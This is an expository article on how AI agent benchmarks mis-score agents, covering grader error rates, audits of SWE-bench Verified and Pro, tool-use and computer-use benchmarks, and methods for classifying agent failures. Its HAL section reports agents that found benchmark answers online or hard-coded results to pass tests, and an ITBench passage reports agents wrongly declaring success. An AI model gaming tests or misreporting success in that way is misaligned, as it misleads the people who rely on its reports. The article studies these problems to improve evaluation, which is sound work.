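Let t be the share of attempts that truly succeed. Let b be the false negative rate, the share of successful attempts that the grader fails, and a the false positive rate, the share of unsuccessful attempts that it passes. Then:

reported score = t × (1 − b) + (1 − t) × a

If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks, and the grader marks 10% of those successes as failures and 5% of the failures as successes, the reported score is 63% plus 1.5%, or 64.5%. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so a score can be nearly right even when many of the grader's verdicts are wrong.

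For two agents with the same error rates, the formula gives:

reported gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

In the best case, a flawed grader has the same error rates for both agents. With the rates above, a true gap of 10 points then shrinks to 8.5, but the better agent still scores higher. When the rates differ between agents, the grader can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two agents both succeed 70% of the time, and the grader never passes a failure but rejects 5% of one agent's successes and 15% of the other's. Their scores will be 66.5% and 59.5%.

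Differences like this change rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found incorrect patches passing the tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

### OpenAI gives up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI's published percentages correspond to 82 seriously flawed tasks: 49 had tests that were too narrow, 26 had tests that were too wide, and 7 had other faults.

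A narrow test requires details that a correct solution could do without. One task concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose and the issue never mentions, so a solution that gives the function any other name fails. SWE-bench's creators meant to exclude tests of newly created functions, but neither their filters nor the 2024 screening removed this task.

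A wide test checks things that nobody asked the agent to do. In one task from the algebra system SymPy, the original programmer fixed three bugs in one pull request. The agent gets a description of only one bug, but the tests cover all three.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%, still well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A model that solved every task except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

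Some models could pass even the unfair tests because they had seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over up to 15 turns about each task, while a judging model checked their answers for details they could only have memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or the wording of the issue for some tasks, and Gemini recited both when given only a task's identifier. This means the false negative rate depends on the model, since a model that has memorized the official fix can pass a narrow test that rejects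 other correct solutions. The exercise didn't measure how many points memorization added to any score.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) set out to capture harder and more realistic programming work. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* says the benchmark was also meant to solve contamination, and criticizes other benchmarks for removing ambiguous issues.

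*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, raised objections and reported an audit of 100 random tasks. Claude apparently did much of the analysis. In many tasks, the tests hardly checked the feature that the agent had to build. In one task, the agent had to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. In another, the original programmers had written an "is not one of" operator that did the opposite of what it should. Their tests expected it to return false for the number 3 and a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so an agent that wrote the operator correctly would fail.

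OpenAI then audited Pro itself and published the results on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the procedure:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. It flagged 286.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and inspect the project's code. A researcher then read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
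3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated from these results that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. It sorts the defects into four types. Two were also found in Verified, namely tests that are too strict and prompts that leave out requirements the tests enforce. The other two are prompts that mislead the agent and tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main defect in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

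The estimate could be too low or too high. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, and some of those may also be broken. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they may have been too quick to call a task broken. Including some sound tasks as a control would have shown how often they made that mistake.

The estimate also conflicts with the scores. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That top score is about 587 tasks, but only 531 remain after subtracting the 200 broken ones, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Weak tests can account for about 30 of these. For the rest, the model may have memorized the official solution or guessed the unstated requirement, or the reviewers may have been too harsh. Because models can pass some broken tasks, subtracting 30 points from a perfect score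 would put the ceiling too low.

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings without the label for each task, so nobody outside the company can settle the question by recalculating scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

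Scale AI doesn't appear to have answered OpenAI's audit directly. It had already removed some outdated or unintended tests on February 9, according to the news section of its *SWE-Bench Pro* software page. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the entire set and thought 15% to 24% of it was unsolvable. The commenter reported the problems on the software page and got no reply.

Vague requests are a fair test only if the grader accepts every reasonable reading of them. An agent on this benchmark gets one attempt, and the hidden tests accept a single reading. A real programmer can ask what the user meant, or deliver something and revise it. Scale's criticism of tidier benchmarks still contains a partial defense, because real requests are often vague and a good programmer copes with that.

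### Benchmarks for tool use

Programming benchmarks aren't unusually bad. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read the full record of 496 attempts on four benchmarks of tool use and decide whether each agent had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. BFCL V4 and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, use mostly fixed checks. LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, which offer tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, rely on a judging model. The intervals are Wilson's:

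| Benchmark | Attempts | Wrong verdicts | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | 112 | 11 | 9.8% | 5.6–16.7% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% | 7.9–22.1% |
| BFCL V4 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | 15.0–26.1% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% | 22.2–40.4% |

A grader sometimes clearly checks for something other than what the user wanted. In one task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent adds $402 and $306 and answers $708, but the grader requires 1628, which includes the canceled flights. In another task, a customer wants to return two orders. The agent transfers the customer to a human without making the return, and passes because the grader counts an unchanged database as correct.

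In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, most failures came from a mismatch between the simulated system's state and the expected one. Some mismatches arose because the agent left out a required action, while others were differences in punctuation or in a part of the system unrelated to the request.

The overall rate of 18.5% needs some caution. Vaghasiya and colleagues say in one place that their experts reviewed "flagged" attempts and in another that they "audited" tasks. If they picked out suspicious cases first, the rates would be too high. That can't have happened with LiveMCPBench, where they reviewed all 95 tasks, but they don't explain how they chose 200 of the roughly 5,000 items in BFCL V4. They also tested only one model on each benchmark, which matters because, under the formula for the reported score, an agent that succeeds more often gives the grader more chances to reject a success. Finally,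 the example about flights comes from tasks labeled "Retail", which is τ²-bench's online shop, so at least one record is mislabeled.

The team also has its own benchmark to promote, Tool-Veritas. It checks facts with fixed rules and uses a judging model only for matters such as tone. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 attempts, a higher rate than for any of the four audited benchmarks. But the tasks and models differed, so Vaghasiya and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled comparison.

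Tool-Veritas, which was designed to fix this problem, is a more useful worked example because both of its error rates are known. The experts counted 365 successes and 55 failures. The grader passed 346 of the successes and none of the failures, so its false-negative rate b is 5.2% and its false-positive rate a is zero. The reported score of 82.4% is therefore 4.5 points below the true 86.9%.

### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

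Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

The variation comes partly from the grader, which has no fixed standard. For each task, a model writes a new list of points that a good answer should cover, then judges the attempt against that list. The benchmark includes steps written by people, but the grader uses them only if it fails to produce a list. The same answer can pass or fail depending on how strict the list is. Because the agent's answers also changed between runs, the experiment can't show how much of the variation came from the grader. Grading one saved run 23 times would have isolated the grader's effect.

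The spread is hard to explain by independent chance on each task. With 95 tasks and an average of 69.4%, chance would produce a standard deviation of 4.7 points if every task were equally likely to be passed, and less if tasks differed in difficulty, as real ones do. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points may still be due to chance, because an estimate from 23 runs is imprecise. But something may also have raised or lowered the scores of whole runs, such as an outage in one of the tools.

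### Failures that were successes

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 public attempts that benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI judges labeled each attempt from the agent's actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the attempts, including every case where the AI judges disagreed, without seeing the AI labels.

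| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Grader wrong | Task broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the failures, 15.3% weren't the agent's fault (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader rejected a valid result in 10.7% of the failures, and the task was broken in 4.7%. One OSWorld task asked the agent to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery information. AssistantBench, which sends agents to the live web, had problems with dead search engines and checks that block bots. WorkArena, which tests office work in business software, had no detected errors in 24 cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

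The interval doesn't account for disagreement among the people and models doing the labeling. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, one group of people found 21 wrong verdicts, the other group found 14, GPT-5.5 found 14, and Claude Sonnet found 8. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found only 8, so an audit based on text logs alone would have missed many of the grader's errors.

Such an error rate can shift a score substantially. If an agent has a reported score of 60%, the other 40% of its attempts were graded as failures. If 10.7% of those were really successes, its true score is 64.3%. That 4.3-point error is nearly as large as the margin for chance, since the 95% interval around 60% extends 5.0 points either way on 369 tasks, the number in OSWorld.

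The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, whereas b is the share of true successes that the grader rejects, which here is 4.3 divided by 64.3, or 6.7%. The difference matters more as agents improve. If b stays at 6.7% and the agent's true success rate rises to 90%, it will score 84%, and 37% of its recorded failures will be grader errors. A similar effect probably contributed to the high rate that OpenAI found among the tasks o3 kept failing, because once agents can do most of the sound tasks, the unsound ones make up much of the tasks they still fail.

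Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so the correction to 64.3% assumes that the grader never passes a bad attempt. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on transactions with digital tokens, illustrates the opposite error. Its full grader checks both the agent's actions and the final state. When its developers regraded 3,195 attempts by the final state alone, 63 more passed. In most of them, the agent had granted an approval that the task forbade. One model's score rose by 3.1 points, and two pairs of neighboring models swapped places in the ranking.

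### Attempts that nobody graded

A score can also be wrong because the grader didn't run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed the published records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) without running any agents. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks, using both a Tool-Calling scaffold written for the benchmark and a Generalist scaffold meant for any task. The Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database. A reader would naturally conclude that general-purpose agents do worse on specialized work.

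But τ-bench grades an attempt only after the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and quit. The customer seldom replied with the signal, and without it the grader didn't run and the software stored a zero. HAL graded 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts and only 51% of the Generalist's.

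Liu replayed the agents' saved actions and applied τ-bench's own rule to the missing attempts. The Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Among the 27 runs in the two scaffolds, 48 of the 351 pairs of runs switched order.

Most of that gain comes from tasks where the right outcome leaves the database unchanged, which τ-bench lets an agent pass by doing nothing. Tool-Calling had benefited from the same rule, so applying it to both scaffolds is fair, but some of the Generalist's new passes may be undeserved. Its score rose less on tasks that require a database change, from 28% to 33%. That gain is firmer evidence because the agent had made the required change in each of the 23 attempts behind it.

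*AGIBenchmark* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the score when some attempts remain unscorable. It counts all of those attempts as failures for the lower bound and as successes for the upper bound. For the Generalist, the bounds would have been about 30% and 79%, a range too wide to be read as a 13-point deficit.

Liu found other faults in HAL's records. The software had counted some model calls twice, so 44 of the 94 rows that Liu could check listed double the true cost. HAL's $666 figure for running Claude Opus 4 on GAIA may therefore be too high. HAL's maintainers reproduced the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but as of November 3 they hadn't corrected the numbers.

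Even fixing a grader can change the order of a leaderboard. When τ²-bench's developers improved the grading of its banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth, although its answers had not changed. A fault in the software for regrading old telecom attempts was far more serious. The software rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, which lowered four sets of results by 59 to 82 points, but it still printed the new scores as usual.

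### Audits or error bars first

Given errors this large, one could argue that researchers should fix their graders before they worry about confidence intervals. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard is a good example. Unlike most leaderboards, it has a column for 95% intervals. Its top entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.7%, and the simple formula gives a margin of 3.6 points. That margin correctly describes chance variation but doesn't account for the possibility that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A reader could easily mistake it for the total uncertainty.

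Most of the work in an audit doesn't help decide whether a two-point lead is luck. If a grader is equally error-prone for two agents, its errors shrink the gap between them without reversing it, while chance can reverse a small gap even with a perfect grader. An interval from a single run is free, so it doesn't take money from the audit, which for Vaghasiya and colleagues required 89 hours of expert time for 496 attempts.

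Repeated runs also help auditors. OpenAI found suspicious tasks by looking for ones that o3 failed repeatedly. With a single run, OpenAI couldn't have distinguished these from tasks that o3 failed by bad luck.

Audit results need error bars too, because audits usually cover only a sample. In the example of the agent that scored 60% on 369 tasks, the sampling error in the audit's 10.7% figure adds little uncertainty. Combining it with the error in the score gives a range of 59% to 69% around the corrected 64.3%. This range is about as wide as the original 55% to 65%, but its center is more than four points higher. Checking 150 attempts was enough to improve the estimate, assuming that the labels were right and false positives were rare. But labels can be wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports seven faults in the researchers' own software for checking benchmarks, including one they introduced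 while fixing another.

Whether grader error or chance deserves attention first depends largely on how well the agents do. On a benchmark with 500 tasks and a grader that rejects 6.7% of successes, an agent with a reported score of 20% loses 1.4 points to grader error and has a margin of error from chance of 3.5 points. An agent with a reported score of 84% loses 6.0 points and has a margin of 3.2. Chance was usually the larger problem on the benchmarks of 2023, where most agents failed most tasks, but grader error is more often the larger problem for the best agents of 2026.

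## Attempts to classify why agents fail

An auditor who reads a failed trajectory to check the grader can also write down what the agent did wrong. Doing this for every failure produces a failure breakdown, which needs named categories, a count for each, and a list of the tasks behind each count. This one describes two invented agents that each passed 60 of 100 tasks:

| Why the attempt failed | Agent A | Agent B |
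|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the job was done | 26 | 3 |
| Finished the job, kept going and undid it | 2 | 24 |
| Misunderstood the request | 7 | 8 |
| Software crashed | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Agent A needs to work longer and Agent B needs to stop sooner. Either fix would probably lower the other agent's score, and a developer who saw only two scores of 60% couldn't tell which agent needed which fix. The developer would also need to see which tasks failed, because if 20 of Agent A's 26 early stops happened on the same website, the problem may be how it reads that site.

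Early benchmarks rarely gave this much detail. The tables in API-Bank and AgentBench give percentages without counts, and the agent papers in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit averaged 0.31 out of 1 on this item. Since 2025, several groups have tried to provide more detail.

### Categories from reading trajectories

Cemri and Pan (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents share the work, for instance with one writing code and another reviewing it. They and their colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers start without a list of categories and develop one from what they read. From 150 trajectories, they derived the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three groups:

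| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task's specification; disobeys its own role; repeats steps; loses the conversation history; doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation; doesn't ask for clarification; drifts off the task; withholds information; ignores another agent's input; acts against its own reasoning |
| Verification | Stops too early; checks the result incompletely or not at all; checks it incorrectly |

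To find out whether different people would apply these labels in the same way, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 90% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. MAST's annotators reached 0.88 after discussing their disagreements and refining the definitions. On systems that hadn't contributed to the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79, which is a better guide to how consistently other people would apply the labels. Cemri and Pan don't claim the list is complete.

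In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) joined researchers at IBM to apply MAST to ITBench, a benchmark where agents diagnose outages and manage costs in companies' computer systems. Trajectories from Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes each, and those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. The researchers conclude that Gemini 3 Flash tends to fail at an isolated point, while small mistakes by GPT-OSS-120B grow into a general breakdown.

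The counts are consistent with that account but don't prove it. Several MAST modes tend to occur together. For example, an agent that doesn't stop when it should will often repeat steps as well, so one fault can receive two labels. For the same reason, percentages in a MAST table are usually shares of labels, not of failed tasks.

Cemri and colleagues' distinction between fatal and benign failure modes is more useful in practice. Benign modes also appear in runs that succeed, so fixing them may gain nothing. Failing to recognize when to stop was among the fatal modes, so they recommend that ordinary code, not the model, decide when the work is finished. They also suggest closing a ticket only on outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, because agents wrongly declared success in nearly all of the failures.

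### Labels for single steps

MAST labels describe a whole trajectory, which can run to thousands of lines. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labeled individual steps and included single agents as well as teams. Four annotators with software debugging experience examined 148 trajectories from GAIA and SWE-bench tasks and recorded 841 errors, nearly six per trajectory. The categories cover errors in reasoning, planning and running software, including specific server errors such as too many requests in a short time.

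Badly formatted output and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. This share partly reflects the experiment's design, because to provoke errors, Deshpande and colleagues added output limits and other constraints to the prompt for the SWE-bench tasks.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to count errors. An agent tried to print the first 20 entries in a list of files, but the list was actually a single string, so the code printed the first 20 characters, one per line. The agent then concluded, without checking further, that the string didn't contain the file paths it had expected. The annotators recorded the printout as a low-impact formatting error and the conclusion as a high-impact hallucination. A breakdown by category would show one error of each type, though correcting one line of code would probably have prevented both.

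### Which step caused the failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, looked for a single cause in each failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. Let Z be 1 if a trajectory fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed trajectory τ, replace one agent's mistake at step t with the right action, and assume that everything after it goes correctly. Call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if:

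Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is labeled the cause. Nobody reran the systems to check, so the labels are three experts' judgments of what would have happened. The experts spent 84 hours labeling, almost half an hour per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, which they settled by discussion.

Who&When's definition assumes that later steps go right, so it attributes the failure to an early mistake even when another agent had the job of catching it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later dataset with three annotators, instead marks the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose an agent copies a wrong date at step 3 and a reviewer approves it at step 10, the last chance to correct it. The failure would be attributed to step 3 under Who&When's definition and to step 10 under the newer rule. Both answers are reasonable,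 but the first suggests fixing the agent that copied the date, and the second suggests fixing the reviewer.

Real agents also succeed on some tasks only some of the time. Correcting step 3 might raise the chance of success from 20% to 70%, but neither definition covers an error that makes failure more likely without guaranteeing it.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the decisive mistakes in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Averaged over both kinds of system in the dataset, with and without access to the right answer, the results were:

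| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The study's best-known figures are 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the decisive step, but they come from different methods. The 14.2% is less than three percentage points better than guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

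The methods were better at identifying which agent failed most often than at diagnosing individual failures. In the one hand-built system the researchers tested, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive mistakes. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though many of the individual verdicts were wrong. But such rough methods might not be enough when the mistakes are spread more evenly among the agents.

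### What scores had hidden

Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere studied logs on a much larger scale for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then had a language model search logs for behaviors they described, such as breaking an instruction, and checked a sample of what it found. Their main analysis covers 1,634 logs from AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

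Some successes were undeserved. In eight AssistantBench cases, the agent found the benchmark's answers on the web. In CORE-Bench and SciCode, agents sometimes hard-coded a plausible result to pass the tests. Without the logs, these attempts look the same as legitimate solutions.

Other attempts failed because of instructions about when and how to answer. AssistantBench's prompt includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes held back a correct answer because it wasn't certain. The benchmark also required a blank reply when an agent couldn't find the answer, but the scaffold's instructions required some text in every reply. Agents that meant to abstain therefore submitted an explanation, which the grader marked wrong.

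A success rate also gives every failure the same weight. An agent that declines to answer scores zero, and so does one that books a flight with the wrong credit card, as some agents did. For a company choosing a booking agent, that difference could matter more than several points of accuracy.

The most expensive problem the researchers found was in a scaffold written for τ-bench, where some of the worked examples in the prompt were actual benchmark tasks. They noticed only after paying for the runs and had to discard the results.

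HAL reports that the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. A task can fall into both groups, and neither percentage measures how many failures the problem caused. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. Finding a fault in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure, unless the fault is rarer in successful runs.

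HAL found that agents that tested their answers were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed than agents that didn't, depending on the benchmark. Checking may well help, but agents may also check more often on easy tasks, where they are more likely to succeed anyway.

### When someone could have caught the failure

A developer who wants to stop an agent before it books a flight can't wait for the log of the finished run. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much various methods could detect before, during and after a run.

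Before a run, only the agent's configuration is available, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether a judging model could identify tools that the agent's job didn't require. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of flagged tools that were unnecessary with the share of unnecessary tools that were flagged. The model scored 0.695 on 1,182 configurations, compared with about 0.60 for flagging every tool. In one of the six data sources, the necessary tool always came first in the list, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest scored perfectly there without using the tools' names. Zhao and colleagues report this as a fault in their data.

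During a run, the methods estimated the risk of failure from the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trajectory. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On 376 attempts at software repairs, a model that used only the size of the run had an ROC-AUC of 0.794 after the first 25%. Adding information about how the steps depended on one another raised this by 0.005, which could be due to chance.

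The strong early-warning result may partly reflect run length, because failed runs in this collection were shorter than successful ones and the size of a run's first quarter reveals its total length. Someone watching a live run would not have this information, since they can't know when a quarter of the run has passed. On 660 τ-bench runs, no method reached 0.70 at any point, even with the complete trajectory.

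Zhao and colleagues had eleven models look for the decisive step in 126 of the Who&When failures after the runs had finished. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 45.2% (95% Wilson interval 37% to 54%). Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated runs. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, which found only about 13% on the same part of the dataset when it read the whole log at once. But the best judges still missed about half of the decisive steps, even though the test left out the hand-built system with the long logs and kept only runs of at most ten steps.

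*CatchBench* also reports its results carefully, with a 95% interval for each of its 138 comparisons. GPT-5.5's lead over the next three judges could be due to chance, so Zhao and colleagues don't declare a winner.

### Function calls, stage by stage

Function calls are short enough for a program to find where most of them go wrong. Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *RGFC*, check each call in three stages and stop at the first failure:

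1. The tool's name must be in the list that the model received.
2. The arguments must fit the tool's schema, the description of what it requires and accepts. No required argument may be missing, and there may be no extra ones.
3. The values must come from the user's request.

Suppose an agent has to call a tool to find the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. A call to a tool that doesn't exist fails at stage 1, a call without `height` fails at stage 2, and a call with `base=12` fails at stage 3. BFCL's grader would score all three calls as zero.

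Garimella and colleagues tested six small models on items from BFCL and two other collections, with lists of between 5 and 3,000 tools. These are the average pass rates when a model got one try:

| Source of the items | Name | Schema | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 65.9% | 55.8% | 50.1% |
| Glaive | 63.8% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| Tool-Call-Data | 66.9% | 48.1% | 60.8% |

The weakest stage differs between sources. On BFCL, the weakest stage is values, so a developer might work on getting the model to copy details accurately. On Tool-Call-Data, it is schema, so software that forces the output into the required structure would help more. Glaive has no clear weakest stage because its two lowest rates differ by 0.6 points. All the rates are averages over very different setups, with standard deviations of about 30 to 40 points, so even BFCL's gap between schema and values is only suggestive.

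The length of the tool list had a much larger effect. On BFCL items, the share of calls that passed all three stages fell from 62.6% with short lists to 9.1% with long ones, and more of the failures occurred at stage 1. These models have around four billion parameters or fewer, so the drop may be smaller for leading models.

A program can apply these checks identically every time, so it can also repeat the same mistake. The check on values looks in the request for the number used in the call. In BFCL's item about a loaded die, the user gives the probability as 60%, and the correct call contains `p=0.6`. On a literal reading of the rule, the correct call would fail and the mistaken `p=60` would pass. Stage 1 also accepts any tool on the list, even one unrelated to the request. When Garimella and colleagues told the models only that the call was wrong and let them retry, the share passing all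 stages rose from 43.8% to 58.6%, but F1 against the reference calls rose only from 0.511 to 0.540.

### Why breakdowns remain rare

TRAIL's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes to read each trajectory and earned $12.66 for each. At that rate, labeling every HAL attempt would have cost about $275,000, nearly seven times as much as running them. If a single agent failed 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, reading those failures would take about 60 hours and cost about $1,300. Many university groups could afford that for their main result, though not for every model in a table.

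Failures are also hard to detect. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary programs, which usually stop with an error message at the point of failure. An agent can make a bad decision, continue without raising an error, and reach a wrong result many steps later, so a developer can't find these failures by searching the log for error messages.

Experts who read the same log may still disagree. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents that solve puzzles together, four experts judged whether the agents had grounded the information they shared. Their agreement was only 0.398 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Finer categories make disagreement more likely. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators chose from a fixed list, and the overlap between their labels was 0.82 for broad categories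 and 0.73 for narrow ones, where 1 means identical labels.

Failure categories developed for one kind of system may not suit another. MAST is based on agents that share a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep their information private. The paper found no equivalent among these agents for three MAST modes: repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations. Some of the modes it identifies are missing from MAST because they can arise only when agents have separate owners or secrets.

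A setting can affect which failures are possible. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) tests agents that can consult a stronger model, and points out that an agent can't ignore advice it never received. An agent that consults more often may therefore have more failures labeled "ignores another agent's input" without being worse at cooperating.

### How well models label failures

If models could label failures reliably, most of the manual work would disappear. Models do fairly well when they only have to name the kind of failure. MAST's automatic annotator agreed with experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, which is high because most failure modes are absent from most trajectories. If the model and the experts used the labels equally often, about 15% of the labels marked a mode as present, and an annotator that never reported any failure would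 have been right about 85% of the time. Kappa is therefore a fairer summary than the 94%.

Later tests are also encouraging. In *Ask Your Advisor*, an automatic labeler picked the same main MAST mode as the reference label in 87.5% of cases. The pipeline in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reached an F1 of 0.91 on broad categories and 0.84 on narrow ones, measured against labels that people had agreed on.

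Models do much worse when they have to find every error and say where it happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, got both the category and the location right for 18.3% of errors on TRAIL's GAIA trajectories and 5.0% on its SWE-bench trajectories. Length is part of the problem. The GAIA trajectories averaged about 287,000 tokens and the longest had 7.5 million, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in about one million. Three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-bench trajectories at all. The models date from early 2025, and *CatchBench*'s results suggest that current ones would do better, at least on short logs.

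Judging models also disagree with one another. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three additional judges given the same final answers and answer key assigned different detailed causes to the failures. The judges didn't have the trajectories, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have disagreed if they had. Still, comparing failure breakdowns from different judges is risky, because a difference between two agents might come from the labeling.

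### Failure counts need intervals too

An agent that passes 95% of 500 tasks leaves 25 failures to classify. If 20 of them are in one category, that category's share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 91% by Wilson's formula. The category is clearly the largest, and a developer should start there, but 25 cases are too few to establish that it causes "four fifths of failures" with any precision.

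The order of categories is often less certain. If one has 12 of the 25 failures and another has 8, their shares are 48% and 32%. The two shares come from the same failures, so the standard error of the gap is:

standard error = √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares and n is the number of failures. The standard error is √(0.7744 / 25), or 17.6 points. The 95% margin on the 16-point gap is about plus or minus 34 points, so the smaller category could easily be the more common one in general.

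These calculations treat the failures as independent. Repeating the benchmark ten times would produce about 250 failures, but many would be the same tasks failing again. TRAIL's 841 errors come from fewer than 150 trajectories, so an interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow.

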